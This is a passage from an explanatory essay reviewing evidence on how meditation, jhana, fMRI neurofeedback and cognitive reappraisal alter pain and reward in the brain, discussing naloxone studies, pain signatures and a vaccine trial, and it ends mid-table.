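Pain relief from placebos, hypnosis and distraction depends partly on the body's own opioids, according to the review *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief*. Zeidan's group tested whether the same is true of meditation by giving people naloxone, the opioid blocker used in the placebo studies, while they meditated during painful heat. MindBlog's *Endogenous opioids are not involved in meditation based pain relief* (2016) reports that meditators given naloxone had more pain relief than the control groups, and that their relief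 did not differ significantly from that of meditators given salt water.

A later analysis from the same laboratory complicates this result. *Self-regulated analgesia in males but not females is mediated by endogenous opioids* (Dean, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) combined two trials with 98 participants, 59 of whom had chronic back pain. Half had learned mindfulness and half the sham version. Everyone meditated during painful heat on two days, once with naloxone and once with salt water. Men's average pain fell from 4.10 to 3.33 out of 10 with salt water, but only from 4.17 to 3.89 with naloxone. Women's fell from 4.60 to 4.23 with salt water and from 4.89 to 4.29 with naloxone, so blocking opioids did not reduce their relief.

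Averaging over both sexes could have hidden an opioid effect in the men. The averages for genuine mindfulness alone show the same pattern. Under naloxone, men's relief fell from 1.0 point to 0.15, while women's rose from 0.6 to 1.0. But the evidence for a sex difference is not strong (P = 0.04), and the researchers designed both trials to look for an opioid effect in everyone. The women's relief with salt water was also not quite significant (P = 0.08).

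The analysis also suggests that relief varies widely. Real and sham meditation, taken together, reduced pain by 18 per cent in the people with back pain but by only 3 per cent in the healthy ones. The patients were about 20 years older on average, so age may explain some of the gap.

In a study of 32 experienced meditators described in *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, naloxone strengthened the pain relief from meditation, whereas it weakens placebo relief. Meditation evidently relies on more than one chemical system, and which ones are involved may depend on the person's sex and experience.

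### Meditation and placebo in the scanner

*Mindfulness meditation and placebo modulate distinct multivariate neural signatures to reduce pain* (Gabriel Riegner and colleagues, 2024) pooled two earlier trials with 115 participants to compare meditation with placebo. It measured the two brain signatures used in the placebo research: the NPS, which tracks the strength of a painful stimulus, and the SIIPS, which tracks much of the rest of reported pain. NCCIH, the US agency that funded the work, reports in its summary, *Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Different Brain Patterns To Reduce Pain*, that mindfulness reduced the NPS and a third signature linked to the negative emotions around pain, but left the SIIPS unchanged. The placebo cream reduced the SIIPS but not the NPS.

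In UC San Diego's *Brain Scans Reveal that Mindfulness Meditation for Pain Is Not a Placebo*, Zeidan calls the brain's responses to meditation and placebo "completely distinct". The placebo result is believable despite a group of only 19, because it matches what Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found in 392 people. The meditation result has less support. The group sizes exactly match those of the 2015 trial combined with Riegner's 2023 trial of 40 people, so the paper is probably a new analysis of old scans rather than an independent replication.

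A fall in the NPS also does not rule out expectation as the cause, because learned sound cues changed the NPS in Necka and colleagues' experiment. The sham group is a better control for expectation, since those people also expected meditation to help and their NPS did not fall. But sham meditation still reduced reported pain compared with the audiobook, while the SIIPS went up, so neither signature accounts for the relief those people felt.

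The 2015 analysis linked relief from the cream to reduced activity in a sensory region, the secondary somatosensory cortex, and relief from mindfulness to greater activity in several regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the insula. These regional results suggested that the cream was more likely than meditation to be dampening the sensory signal, whereas the NPS results suggested the opposite. The findings do not necessarily contradict each other, because a score that adds up activity across the brain can fall while some regions become more active. But the difference makes it risky to infer where meditation acts from either result alone.

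### A longer course and lifelong practice

Wielgosz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training*, studied much longer training than four short sessions. They randomly assigned people to a standard eight-week course in mindfulness-based stress reduction, which teaches sitting and walking meditation and yoga; to a health course of the same length with equally supportive teaching but no mindfulness; or to a waiting list. They also tested 30 long-term meditators who had practised for at least three years and attended several intensive retreats.

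The NPS response to heat was 0.43 standard deviations lower after the mindfulness course than after the health course (P = 0.050). Yet the mindfulness group did not report less pain than the health group, and unpleasantness fell by a similar amount in both. If the NPS measured what people felt, the mindfulness group should also have reported more relief.

The long-term meditators showed the opposite combination. They found the heat about one standard deviation less unpleasant than people who had never meditated did, and somewhat less intense, but their NPS and SIIPS scores were no different on average.

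| Meditators and comparison | Reported pain | NPS | SIIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegner and colleagues: four sessions, against audiobook | Lower | Lower | No change |
| Wielgosz and colleagues: eight-week course, against health course | No difference | Lower | No difference |
| Wielgosz and colleagues: long-term meditators, against non-meditators | Lower | No difference | No difference |

(The abstract of Wielgosz and colleagues' paper states that the mindfulness course reduced the SIIPS by 0.37 standard deviations more than the health course did. The detailed results give a difference of 0.01.)

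Among the long-term meditators, those who had spent more hours on retreat had lower SIIPS scores (P = 0.027) and reported less intense pain, but hours of daily practice at home showed no such association. Wielgosz and colleagues suggest that training acts first on the sensory signal and later on how people think about it. But they compared different people at a single time, and people who keep meditating for years may have differed from others before they began. The commentary *Can You Feel the Burn?* adds that the researchers had not preregistered the direction of the effects they expected.

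The trial's participants were not meditating during the test, as Zeidan pointed out to MDedge, which gives it an advantage over his own experiments. Those experiments showed only how people could change pain while meditating, after four sessions of training. If the lower NPS after eight weeks is real, it reflects a change that lasted outside meditation.

### The same pain, but less unpleasant

Studies of Zen meditators by Grant and colleagues suggest that experts do not block the sensory signal. A 2011 study, listed in the review *Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception*, compared 13 meditators with 13 controls. Both groups rated their pain at 6 to 7 out of 10, but the meditators received heat averaging 49.9°C and the controls 47.9°C. During the pain, activity in the meditators' sensory regions stayed high, while activity in regions involved in evaluation fell.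 The extra two degrees could account for some of the sensory activity, but could not easily explain the drop in evaluative regions.

*Dynamic processes of mindfulness-based alterations in pain perception* proposes a model to reconcile the findings in beginners and experts. In this model, beginners get relief by actively regulating their response to pain, which takes extra activity in brain regions that handle thought and emotion. Experts no longer need to do this because they have stopped adding the worry and judgement that usually accompany pain. The model fits Grant's results and the unchanged NPS in long-term meditators, but it does not explain why the NPS fell in beginners, since regulating a response to pain need not weaken the pain signal.

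Several studies find that expert meditators experience pain as less unpleasant but no less intense. One of them compared novices with people who had more than 10,000 hours of practice (Lutz and colleagues, in *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*). The experts also had less activity in anxiety-related brain regions before the painful heat began. A 2021 study by Zorn and colleagues, included in *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain*, again found a difference only in unpleasantness. The best predictor of this difference was cognitive defusion, the ability to see thoughts as passing events and not as facts. But the long-term meditators in the Wielgosz study also rated pain as less intense, and those in Grant's study needed hotter stimuli to reach the same pain intensity.

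Unpleasantness is the rating closer to the reward signal. If it falls while the sensation stays the same, the reward function may have changed, as in the hand-cooling experiment. A simpler possibility is that the expert has removed one of the function's inputs and left the function itself unchanged. Suppose that a burn contributes 5 points of unpleasantness and the thought "this is harming me, and it may get worse" contributes another 3. A novice's total is 8. An expert who feels the same burn without the thought has a total of 5 under the same reward function.

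The link with defusion and the lower activity in brain regions associated with anxiety favour this explanation. A sudden, unannounced burn would be a good test, because it would leave little time for dread or for deciding how to respond. Participants in Wielgosz and colleagues' study always received a cue before the heat.

### Jhana

Meditation can also produce pleasure. Buddhist texts describe eight states of deep concentration called jhanas, and an article in Asterisk explains how people now learn them. The meditator brings up a pleasant feeling, for example by thinking of a loved one, and concentrates on it until it grows. The first four jhanas run roughly from euphoria through joy and contentment to calm, and the higher ones are more like leaving the body. Stephen Zerfas, who co-founded the jhana retreat company Jhourney, describes them as "the opposite of a panic attack". Noticing pleasure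 in jhana produces more pleasure, just as noticing fear in a panic attack produces more fear.

People disagree about how hard this is. A fifth-century Buddhist manual estimates that only one person in a hundred or a thousand can manage each step. Jhourney reports that 70 per cent of participants in its early retreats succeeded within 40 hours of practice. However, the company has an interest in a high success rate and relies on people's own descriptions to decide who has succeeded. Some Buddhists also suspect that the modern version is a weak imitation of the original.

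The article's author had little meditation experience and had turned down two invitations to a retreat. She reached what she took to be the first jhana within an hour of practice, and compared it to the drug MDMA taking effect just as the bass drops in a song. Zerfas asked her whether the feeling was joy or euphoria, and the next day confirmed that she had reached the first two jhanas. She was a reluctant participant, but the retreat focused on jhanas and Zerfas was running it.

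Brain scans have added little so far. In 2013 Hagerty and colleagues used functional MRI and EEG to study a single meditator, and concluded that he was stimulating his own dopamine and opioid reward system without any outside stimulus. They wrote that he was the only person in the United States with the necessary training who would agree to take part. Functional MRI tracks blood flow and EEG tracks electrical activity, so the researchers could only infer from the pattern of activity that dopamine and opioids were released.

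Asterisk describes two later studies. In the first, from 2019, the brain activity of 29 meditators during jhana resembled that of non-dreaming sleep. The second, which Matthew Sacchet of Harvard Medical School co-authored in 2023, again had one subject and found unusual activity patterns that the researchers likened to other altered states of consciousness. The three studies describe the brain in jhana quite differently, but researchers also define the jhanas differently and may not all have been studying the same state. None of the results measures how much pleasure a person feels, so the evidence for extreme bliss is still meditators' own reports.

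If accounts of jhana are even roughly right, it poses a problem for the idea of reward as an anchor, even though it need not change the reward function. The pleasure of eating chocolate depends on having some, whereas a meditator who can amplify a faint pleasant feeling by attending to it controls an input to the function directly, with nothing in the outside world to limit it.

### Why not do it constantly?

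Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described jhana as far more pleasurable than sex, available on demand and free of side effects. Yet he kept up a normal job and social life, and often forgot that jhana was an option. In 2022, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander concluded on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that if such reports are accurate, jhana is almost as pleasurable as anything can be but hardly reinforces the behaviour that leads to it. He doubted that normal models of reward could explain this.

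Suppose concentrating has a reward of −3 and the bliss that follows has a reward of 10. The standard learning rule predicts instead that the value of sitting down to meditate will rise with practice to 7. It therefore predicts that someone whose alternative each evening is worth 2 will meditate every night.

Learning to predict the pleasure of jhana accurately would make it less surprising but no less attractive. When the bliss is exactly as good as expected, the prediction error falls to zero, but the value is still 7. People choose by value, so they keep going to work even when their salary is predictable.

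The Asterisk article suggests, however, that the bliss itself shrinks. Within two days its author found the first jhana sickly and exhausting, and asked the organisers for help because she no longer wanted it. A day later it had become mild and enjoyable, and soon it was "no longer all that interesting", though she could still enter it. This resembles losing interest in a food after eating a lot of it, which is a change of state. It would explain why people don't spend all day in jhana, but not why someone would forget about it for weeks, unless the appetite for it returns very slowly.

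Alexander points to the difference between wanting and liking, and jhana might be an extreme case of liking without wanting. Cravings often begin with a cue, such as the smell of food, and jhana, which starts with closed eyes and a quiet mind, has few cues. But Hagerty and colleagues concluded, perhaps on weak evidence, that jhana does involve the dopamine system.

There are also signs that jhana reinforces behaviour. Zerfas discovered a euphoric state by accident and used meditation to return to it daily for two years before he learned its name. Cammarata said he had become less interested in casual sex because jhana was an easier source of pleasure, so it was affecting his choices. At the height of her retreat, the Asterisk author kept slipping into the first jhana unintentionally, as people do with habits.

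Alexander asks what would happen if the pleasure were real but did not register in the brain's reward system. Someone who had studied for six months expecting a reward of 8 would get 0, a prediction error of −8. After succeeding, the person would then learn to avoid meditation and perhaps similar projects. Cammarata's continued practice is hard to reconcile with this, although a person can also decide to meditate by reasoning about its benefits. The scent test from the cold plunge example would help distinguish these explanations. If meditators came to seek out an unfamiliar incense that they had smelled only during jhana, they must have learned from the pleasure.

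Effort may explain much of the rest. Alexander asks readers how far away a town with free and unlimited food, sex, entertainment and friendship would have to be before they went less than once a week. Many people would probably give a fairly short distance. People already neglect pleasures that take a little effort, and jhana takes sustained concentration, which is hardest when one is tired or upset. Cammarata failed for several years before he first succeeded.

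The reports may also be exaggerated. There is no common scale for comparing jhana with sex or MDMA, and people who have spent months learning to reach it have reason to remember it as extraordinary. If jhana is about as good as a long hot bath, it isn't puzzling that someone would like it, do it sometimes and forget about it in a busy week. But exaggeration alone doesn't explain why a reluctant beginner would ask for help because the pleasure was too strong.

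Finally, the people who describe jhana in public are not a random sample. Cammarata says he has always had an unusually high baseline mood, and a person who already feels good may gain less from feeling better. Someone who lost a job because they meditated all day would be less likely to post cheerful accounts online or appear in an article about the benefits. Many teachers in the modern Vipassana movement, the tradition behind much Western mindfulness, discouraged jhana as a hedonistic distraction, and they may have had students who would not stop practicing it.

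## Biofeedback and training of the brain's reward regions

Meditators can judge whether a technique is working only by how they feel. Biofeedback adds an instrument that measures something people can't easily sense, such as their heart rate or the activity of a brain region, and presents it as a moving bar or a tone. People try different things and keep doing whatever moves the signal in the right direction. When the signal comes from the brain, researchers call the method neurofeedback.

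Neurofeedback can target the reward system. A person who could raise activity there as directly as they move a finger might be able to make anything feel rewarding. But someone in training might learn to think of something pleasant, which excites the system in the ordinary way. Researchers have struggled to tell direct from indirect control since the early days of biofeedback.

### Miller's paralysed rats

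In the 1960s most psychologists believed that reward could train only the muscles an animal moves voluntarily, not the heart or gut. The American psychologist Neal Miller set out to prove them wrong. A rat can speed up its heart by struggling, so Miller and his colleague Leo DiCara paralysed rats with curare, a drug that stops nerves from moving the muscles. A ventilator kept the rats breathing. Each time a rat's heart rate moved in the chosen direction, they sent a pulse of electricity into a part of its brain that rats will work to stimulate. Miller and DiCara reported that some rats learned to speed up their hearts and others to slow them down.

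The effect then shrank from one experiment to the next, until nobody could produce it. Miller led the search for the reason. He and Barry Dworkin tried to repeat the result with more than 2,000 rats, and in 1986 they reported that they had failed. Curare may have been part of the problem. How experimenters gave the drug and handled the rats beforehand could strongly affect heart rate. Some critics also argued that curare blocked the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, so thoroughly that the rats could not have learned what Miller reported.

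People can change their heart rate, but they can do it by breathing differently or thinking of something frightening. Miller's rat experiments had seemed to show that reward could train an internal organ without help from the muscles, but the results failed to replicate.

### Watching one's own brain

Most recent work on reward uses functional MRI. Sulzer, Haller and colleagues (2013), in *Real-time fMRI neurofeedback*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers choose a target region, often by scanning the person during a task known to activate it. The person then tries to raise the region's activity for 15 to 30 seconds, rests for about as long, and repeats this several times while a display of the activity updates roughly every two seconds. In a transfer run, the researchers turn off the display to see whether the person can still raise the activity. They may also test afterwards whether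 the training has changed behaviour or feelings.

Heartbeat, breathing and head movements also affect the scanner's signal, so a trainee could move the bar without changing activity in the target region. Researchers can reduce this problem by displaying the difference between two regions, since breathing should affect both in much the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether to suggest mental strategies or let people find their own. Sulzer and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which 16 people failed to control a language area of the brain until the researchers told them how. In other experiments, people learned without instructions.

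### Pain and the anterior cingulate cortex

In 2005 Christopher deCharms, Sean Mackey and colleagues used a single session of neurofeedback to train people to control the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, which is also involved in placebo pain relief. The display showed a virtual fire. MIT Technology Review reported that healthy volunteers and people with chronic pain learned to control both the activity and their pain.

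The study had better controls for the healthy volunteers than for the patients. According to the systematic review *Neurofeedback for Pain Management*, eight healthy people received real feedback and 28 went through similar procedures without it. Some of the 28 watched a recording of another person's brain activity, or activity from a different region of their own brain. Eight patients received brain feedback and only four served as controls. Those four trained with biofeedback from the body instead, and may have expected less from it than from watching their own brain activity in a scanner.

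DeCharms said at the time that the method was not ready for clinical use and that long-term trials were under way. His company, Omneuron, planned a trial of 144 people with chronic pain, starting in September 2007. MedPath's *Treatment Of Chronic Pain Using Real-time Functional MRI Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the trial's status as unknown and its last update as 15 years ago.

Later studies give stronger evidence that people can learn to control such regions than that doing so changes their pain. In *Self-Regulation of Brain Activity in Patients with Postherpetic Neuralgia*, six of eight people with nerve pain after shingles learned to control the same region. In *Cortical networks underlying successful control of nociceptive processing using real-time fMRI*, people raised and lowered activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula during painful stimulation, but their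 ratings of the pain's intensity and unpleasantness did not change. Thibault and MacPherson (2017), in *Neurofeedback with fMRI*, reviewed 99 experiments on many kinds of behaviour. Most suggested that people could regulate the chosen brain signal, but few replications confirmed effects on behaviour.

Earlier studies had found that people report less pain when a brain rhythm called alpha is stronger. *Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* (Hohn, Tiemann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing alpha changes pain. Researchers trained 75 volunteers to shift the balance of alpha between the two sides of the brain by attending to one hand or the other, while a laser delivered brief painful pulses to the left hand. The balance shifted as intended in both directions, but pain ratings did not change with it. The link between alpha and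 pain in earlier studies may therefore not be causal, in which case learning to control the rhythm would not affect pain.

### Training a pain signature

A better target might be a brain pattern that follows felt pain closely. *Modulating subjective pain perception with decoded Montreal Neurological Institute-space neurofeedback* (Berman, Cushing and colleagues, 2024) targeted the SIIPS, the signature that placebo creams reduce. The researchers randomly assigned seven people to raise it and nine to lower it. On each of three training days, the volunteers made 128 attempts to enlarge a circle on a screen, and a larger circle earned them more money. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew what the circle measured, and nobody received painful heat during training.

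The group rewarded for lowering the SIIPS learned to do so without changing the NPS, which tracks the strength of a painful stimulus. The group rewarded for raising the SIIPS did not learn to raise it. On the final day, people in the first group who had lower SIIPS scores during feedback also rated painful heat as milder. Expectation probably does not explain the difference between the groups, because 14 of the 16 volunteers believed they were lowering pain-related activity, including six of the seven rewarded for raising it.

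This result comes closer than the others to showing a change in how the brain turns a given nociceptive signal into pain, but it rests on a correlation among nine people. Berman and colleagues also reset the heat before the final pain test so that each person would rate it about 50 out of 100, which would have hidden any general fall in sensitivity. Volunteers saw the moving dots from their training during half of the test trials, and this made no significant difference to their pain, so the training had not turned the dots into a cue for relief.

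### When sham feedback works too

A convincing placebo is harder to design for neurofeedback than for a pill. A sugar pill can look and taste like a real one, but people given sham neurofeedback may notice that the feedback bar moves whatever they do. If they don't notice, they still spend an hour trying, receive expert attention and seem to succeed, any of which might make them feel better.

Fake feedback can improve mood by itself. The review *Functional Neuroimaging Correlates of Placebo Response in Patients* describes an experiment in which 20 patients received infusions of salt water that they believed was a fast-acting antidepressant. A screen then showed what they took to be their brain's response. Their mood improved more after positive fake feedback.

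Some trials have found similar benefits from real and sham training. *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults* reports a trial in people at elevated risk of internet gaming disorder. The training aimed to reduce activity in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a midbrain region that supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens and other parts of the brain. Participants given real feedback lowered their VTA activity more than those given sham feedback (P = 0.02). Craving fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them (P = 0.10).

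The editorial *Neuromodulatory Interventions for Pain* discusses a review of 24 studies in which pain sometimes improved whether or not people had changed the targeted activity. A meta-analysis of fMRI feedback for mental health, reported by Neuroscience News, estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a randomly chosen treated person improved more than a randomly chosen person given a placebo procedure. If the treatment had no specific effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

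Good feedback is itself a reward, which further complicates training a reward region. *Success and failure of controlling the real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* found that activity in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, increased with how favourable the feedback was, so a rising bar may increase the activity it is meant to display. Withholding feedback removes this effect but may discourage people, as might feedback that moves the wrong way. Transfer runs, which have no display, are therefore especially important.

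### Turning up the dopamine region

MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016) trained people to raise activity in the ventral tegmental area (VTA). They scanned 73 people, according to KQED. Alison Adcock, the study's senior author, recalled that the volunteers could not reliably raise VTA activity at first when asked to motivate themselves. They did better once they could watch a meter of their VTA activity.

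The trained group could still raise and sustain VTA activity after the researchers removed the meter, so the excitement of seeing it rise can't explain the result. Neuroscience News, which reprints the study's abstract, reports that three comparison groups could not sustain activity in their target regions. One received no feedback, one false feedback, and one real feedback from the nucleus accumbens. The false-feedback group is the most informative because its members also had a moving display to encourage them.

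The test showed that people could use the skill without the meter, but it did not show that the skill would last for months. Learning to work without feedback may also take more than one session. The trial protocol *Co-Boost* describes a pilot study in which regular cocaine users raised midbrain activity by imagining rewards other than drugs, but could not do so without feedback after a single session. Those who had used more cocaine, or craved it more, were worse at raising the activity. Heavy drug use might have weakened the response to other rewards, but the correlation cannot show which came first.

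MacInnes and colleagues also had not yet tested whether the training changed people's behaviour, as Adcock cautioned (Duke Today, 2016). More VTA activity might have made people work harder or learn faster, or it might have had no effect outside the scanner.

Trainees' descriptions suggest how they moved the meter. In Scientific American's *Training the Brain's Motivation Center*, a colleague of the researchers recalls lying in the scanner and imagining winning a race before thousands of cheering spectators, at which point the bar jumped. In another midbrain study, *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, the researchers suggested imagining food, achievements, friends or romance. MacInnes (2015), in *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, describes the skill as learning to generate states of mind that excite the VTA. In a follow-up by the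 same group, Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues (2018) also describe trainees using their own motivational images, but note that the mechanism of learning was still unknown.

### Reward training before a vaccine

In mice, activating dopamine neurons in the VTA has improved recovery from bacterial infection and slowed the growth of lung tumours. A randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026 tested whether people who raised their own VTA activity would respond better to a vaccine. According to The Mental Elf's *Can positive expectations tune the immune system?*, the trial included 85 healthy adults, of whom 34 trained the reward system (the VTA and nucleus accumbens together), 34 trained other brain networks, and 17 received no feedback.

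An earlier version of the paper, *Upregulation of Reward Mesolimbic Activity via fMRI-Neurofeedback Improves Vaccination Efficiency in Humans* (Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure in more detail. Before each run, trainees listed four mental strategies of their own, such as recalling a trip. They picked one for each attempt, then saw a score from 1 to 10 and a smiley face. All participants received a hepatitis B vaccine and gave blood two and four weeks later. Trainees received the vaccine immediately after their last session.

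Training the reward system did not produce a better antibody response. The three groups did not differ significantly (P = 0.565 in the earlier version), and Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026), the publisher's press release, reports the same for the published trial. The positive result came from pooling the two feedback groups. The researchers excluded seven people who had not responded to the vaccine and one who had dropped out. Among the remaining 60, those whose VTA activity rose more during training had a larger increase in antibodies.

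| Brain area | Correlation with antibody increase | Thoughts more common when activity was high |
|---|---|---|
| VTA | 0.31 (P = 0.018) | Positive expectation |
| Nucleus accumbens | −0.01 | Love, other people, positive feelings, calm |
| Control networks | 0.11 | Pleasure |

(The figures come from the earlier version.)

A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in antibodies. Talma Hendler, one of the researchers, told the Guardian that the trial showed the effect "in what seems to be a causal manner", a remark quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Positive Thinking Might Boost Your Immune System's Responses to Vaccines*. The random assignment doesn't support this causal claim, because it determined which feedback people received, not how well they raised their VTA activity. People who were healthier or better rested might have done better at the training and also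 made more antibodies.

Lubianiker and colleagues tested some alternative explanations. People's motivation before training did not explain the link, and success at raising activity in the control networks did not predict antibodies. But the control-network test involved only 30 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.45. A correlation as strong as the one for the VTA falls well within that range.

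The trial was very unlikely to find a difference in vaccine response between the groups, because VTA activity did not rise significantly more in the reward group than in the control group. People in both groups were hoping for a high score, which may have activated the VTA regardless of which region the score measured. The trial therefore does not show whether raising VTA activity strengthens the response to a vaccine.

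### What the trainees learned

The mental strategies are more useful than the antibodies for deciding whether people altered a reward function. High VTA activity was weakly associated with looking forward to something, but not with pleasure, love or calm. This would be expected if trainees were exciting the system through their predictions, because dopamine neurons respond to predictions of reward, and a person can call up a prediction by imagining something good.

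The standard learning rule suggests that such a forecast would be hard to exploit for long. Suppose lying in the scanner has a value of 0, and a daydream about winning a race leads the brain to expect a reward of 5. Entering the daydream produces a prediction error of 0 + 5 − 0 = 5. If no reward follows, leaving it produces an error of 0 + 0 − 5 = −5. The two errors cancel, and with repetition the brain should learn to expect less from the daydream. A daydream that is enjoyable in itself can keep its value, but in that case the reward function hasn't changed and is responding to a thought.

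After the 2005 pain study, the British Psychological Society asked whether brain images had allowed people to master their thoughts, or whether their thoughts had allowed them to control their brains. The evidence on the reward regions better fits the second description. People see on the meter which thoughts work and learn to repeat them. Berman and colleagues similarly suggest that neurofeedback may differ little from learning any other skill.

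Some neurofeedback works without a deliberate strategy, and it could in principle change the underlying rule that determines what is rewarding. Berman and colleagues cite an experiment in which training patterns of activity in the cingulate cortex increased or decreased how much people liked faces. But a face could gain appeal through a learned association, as a flavour does when it comes with glucose, without any change to that rule.

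A changed reward function should alter the response to a real reward when the person is not trying to do anything. The gaming trial came closest to testing this. After training, the VTA's response to gaming cues fell more in the group with real feedback than in the sham group, but the difference was not quite significant (P = 0.06), and a cue only predicts a reward. The vaccination researchers scanned all participants while they won small sums of money, but only before training. Repeating the scan afterwards, with the trainees told not to use their strategies, could have shown whether the response to the money itself had changed.

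## Cognitive reappraisal of pain, craving and expected reward

Volunteers in the neurofeedback studies moved the meter mostly by changing what they thought about. Cognitive reappraisal, which needs no meter, means changing how one feels about an event by interpreting it differently. For example, a passenger who is shoved on a train might be furious until they see that the person who shoved them has fainted. The passenger is then no longer angry, even though the shove hurt just as much.

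A passenger who looked at their phone to forget the shove would be using distraction, which moves attention away from the event. One who stayed furious but kept a neutral expression would be using suppression, which hides the outward signs of a feeling. Moodie (2020) also treats self-distancing (viewing an event as an outsider would) as a separate strategy, but many researchers count it as a kind of reappraisal.

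Reappraisal may or may not contradict the assumption that reward is fixed, depending on whether interpreting events is part of the reward function. If it is, people can change the function by thinking. If the function instead takes an interpretation as one of its inputs, a new interpretation changes only that input.

### Experiments with upsetting pictures

In the usual experiment, a word on a screen cues volunteers either to respond naturally to an upsetting picture or to reappraise it, for example by imagining the scene happened long ago. They see the picture for several seconds and then rate how bad they feel. The researchers compare ratings and brain activity under the two instructions.

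The size of the effect varies widely between studies. In *It's all connected!* (2025), 31 people gave pictures an average negative rating of 4.52 when they simply viewed them and 4.26 when they reappraised them, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. They also remembered the reappraised pictures slightly better, which suggests that they had not just stopped paying attention. In *The Role of Cognitive Control in Older Adult Cognitive Reappraisal*, ratings dropped by 2.4 standard deviations.

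Buhle and colleagues combined 48 brain-imaging studies in *Cognitive reappraisal of emotion* (2014). Reappraisal consistently activated regions involved in deliberate control, along with the lateral temporal cortex, which helps represent what things mean. Among regions linked to emotion, it consistently altered activity only in the amygdala, on both sides of the brain. They concluded that people use deliberate control to change the meaning of a picture, and that the new meaning then reduces activity in the amygdala, which would make reappraisal an input change.

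Amygdala activity is a poor measure of how bad someone feels, however, because the amygdala also responds to things that are not unpleasant. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, a preregistered analysis of 40 datasets with 2,175 people, compared three common measures of how well a person reappraises: questionnaires, ratings during the task, and the fall in amygdala activity. It found no single ability underlying all three. The control regions were also active while people were simply having an emotion, so their activity does not reliably show that someone is reappraising.

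### Imagining a blanket or a fire

Pain allows a better test because the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) is more specific to pain than the amygdala is to distress. Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, scanned 33 people while a probe heated the forearm to between 44.3 and 49.3°C. In most scanning runs, the volunteers just felt the heat and rated it.

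In one run, the researchers asked the volunteers to imagine as hard as they could that the heat was less painful than it was. They asked them to concentrate on its pleasant warmth, "like a blanket on a cold day", and to picture their skin as cool from being outdoors. In another run, the volunteers imagined that the heat was more painful than it was, picturing their skin pressed against glowing metal and starting to sizzle and melt. Half the volunteers did the pleasant run first and half did the unpleasant one first.

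Imagining the burn raised pain ratings by about 14 points compared with simply feeling the heat, and imagining the blanket lowered them by about 13. One extra degree of heat raised ratings by about 22 points, so each effect was equivalent to a change of a little under two-thirds of a degree.

The NPS rose by 2.4 units for each degree of heat. If imagination had acted like a change in temperature, it would have changed the NPS by about 1.5 units in each direction. The actual change was 0.05 units (P = 0.90), and the margin of error excludes an effect of 1.5. The evidence is slightly less clear for attempts to make pain worse. When people imagined the burn, part of the cortex that receives nociceptive signals was more active than when they just felt the heat, although the NPS within that area did not rise significantly (P = 0.07).

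Woo and colleagues told volunteers to think of a volume dial. Turning down a dial reduces a loud sound more than a quiet one, but imagination shifted the ratings by about the same amount at every temperature. This looks more like a second quantity, good or bad, being added to the burn than a change in sensitivity to heat. The expert meditator in the earlier example felt better by removing the thought of harm from the total. The volunteers may have added a thought of comfort, which a fixed reward function could handle in the same way. But pain ratings are inexact, and equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in pain.

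### The path through the nucleus accumbens

Woo and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out how imagination changed the ratings. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as activity in a brain region. Suppose an instruction raises a region's activity by 2 units, and each extra unit goes with 3 points less pain when the instruction and the heat are held constant. The region then accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 points of relief. If the total relief is 10 points, the other 4 came by another route. If either link is zero, the region accounts for none of the relief.

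Hotter stimuli strongly raised the NPS response, and a higher response was strongly associated with more pain. Imagination did not change the NPS response, so the NPS could not explain why imagination changed pain ratings.

A path with three links could explain the change in pain. Activity in the nucleus accumbens was highest when people imagined less pain. Higher activity there was associated with higher activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain that helps assign value, which in turn was associated with less pain. The path held up after the researchers accounted for temperature and the NPS, and a search of the whole brain found no other region that could replace either of the two. Reversing the order of the two regions gave no significant result. Temperature had no effect on the accumbens.

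The NPS was still about three times as strong a predictor of pain as the prefrontal region. Mediation analysis also doesn't prove that the path produced the relief. The researchers controlled the heat and the instructions but not activity in either brain region, so some other process could have changed both the activity and the ratings. The result also fits loosely with the picture studies, where Buhle and colleagues found no consistent increase in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex during reappraisal.

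### Saying what the experimenter wants to hear

Volunteers who have just tried to imagine less pain know they are expected to report less, which can bias their ratings. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It is a more serious problem here than in placebo studies, where a hidden dose of naloxone can remove the relief without the volunteer knowing. It could also produce Woo and colleagues' main result, because people who felt the same pain but adjusted their answers would have changed ratings and an unchanged NPS.

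Woo and colleagues consider this possibility but think it is premature to dismiss the effect as bias. They point out that the connection between the accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has predicted which people with recent back pain would develop chronic pain, so it matters for more than ratings. This makes a real effect more plausible. But both regions are also active in many kinds of decision, perhaps including the choice of which rating to give, and the study was not designed to distinguish a real effect from bias.

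The evidence against demand effects is better for the picture experiments, because researchers also measured responses that are hard to fake. *The Neural Bases of Distraction and Reappraisal* (McRae, 2010) reports that reappraisal lowers bodily signs of arousal as well as reported distress. *Individual differences in the habitual use of cognitive reappraisal* reports that it also reduces the late positive potential, an electrical brain response associated with processing emotion.

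In the study of older adults, viewing pictures with detachment reduced three measures:

| Measure | Fall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reported distress | 2.44 |
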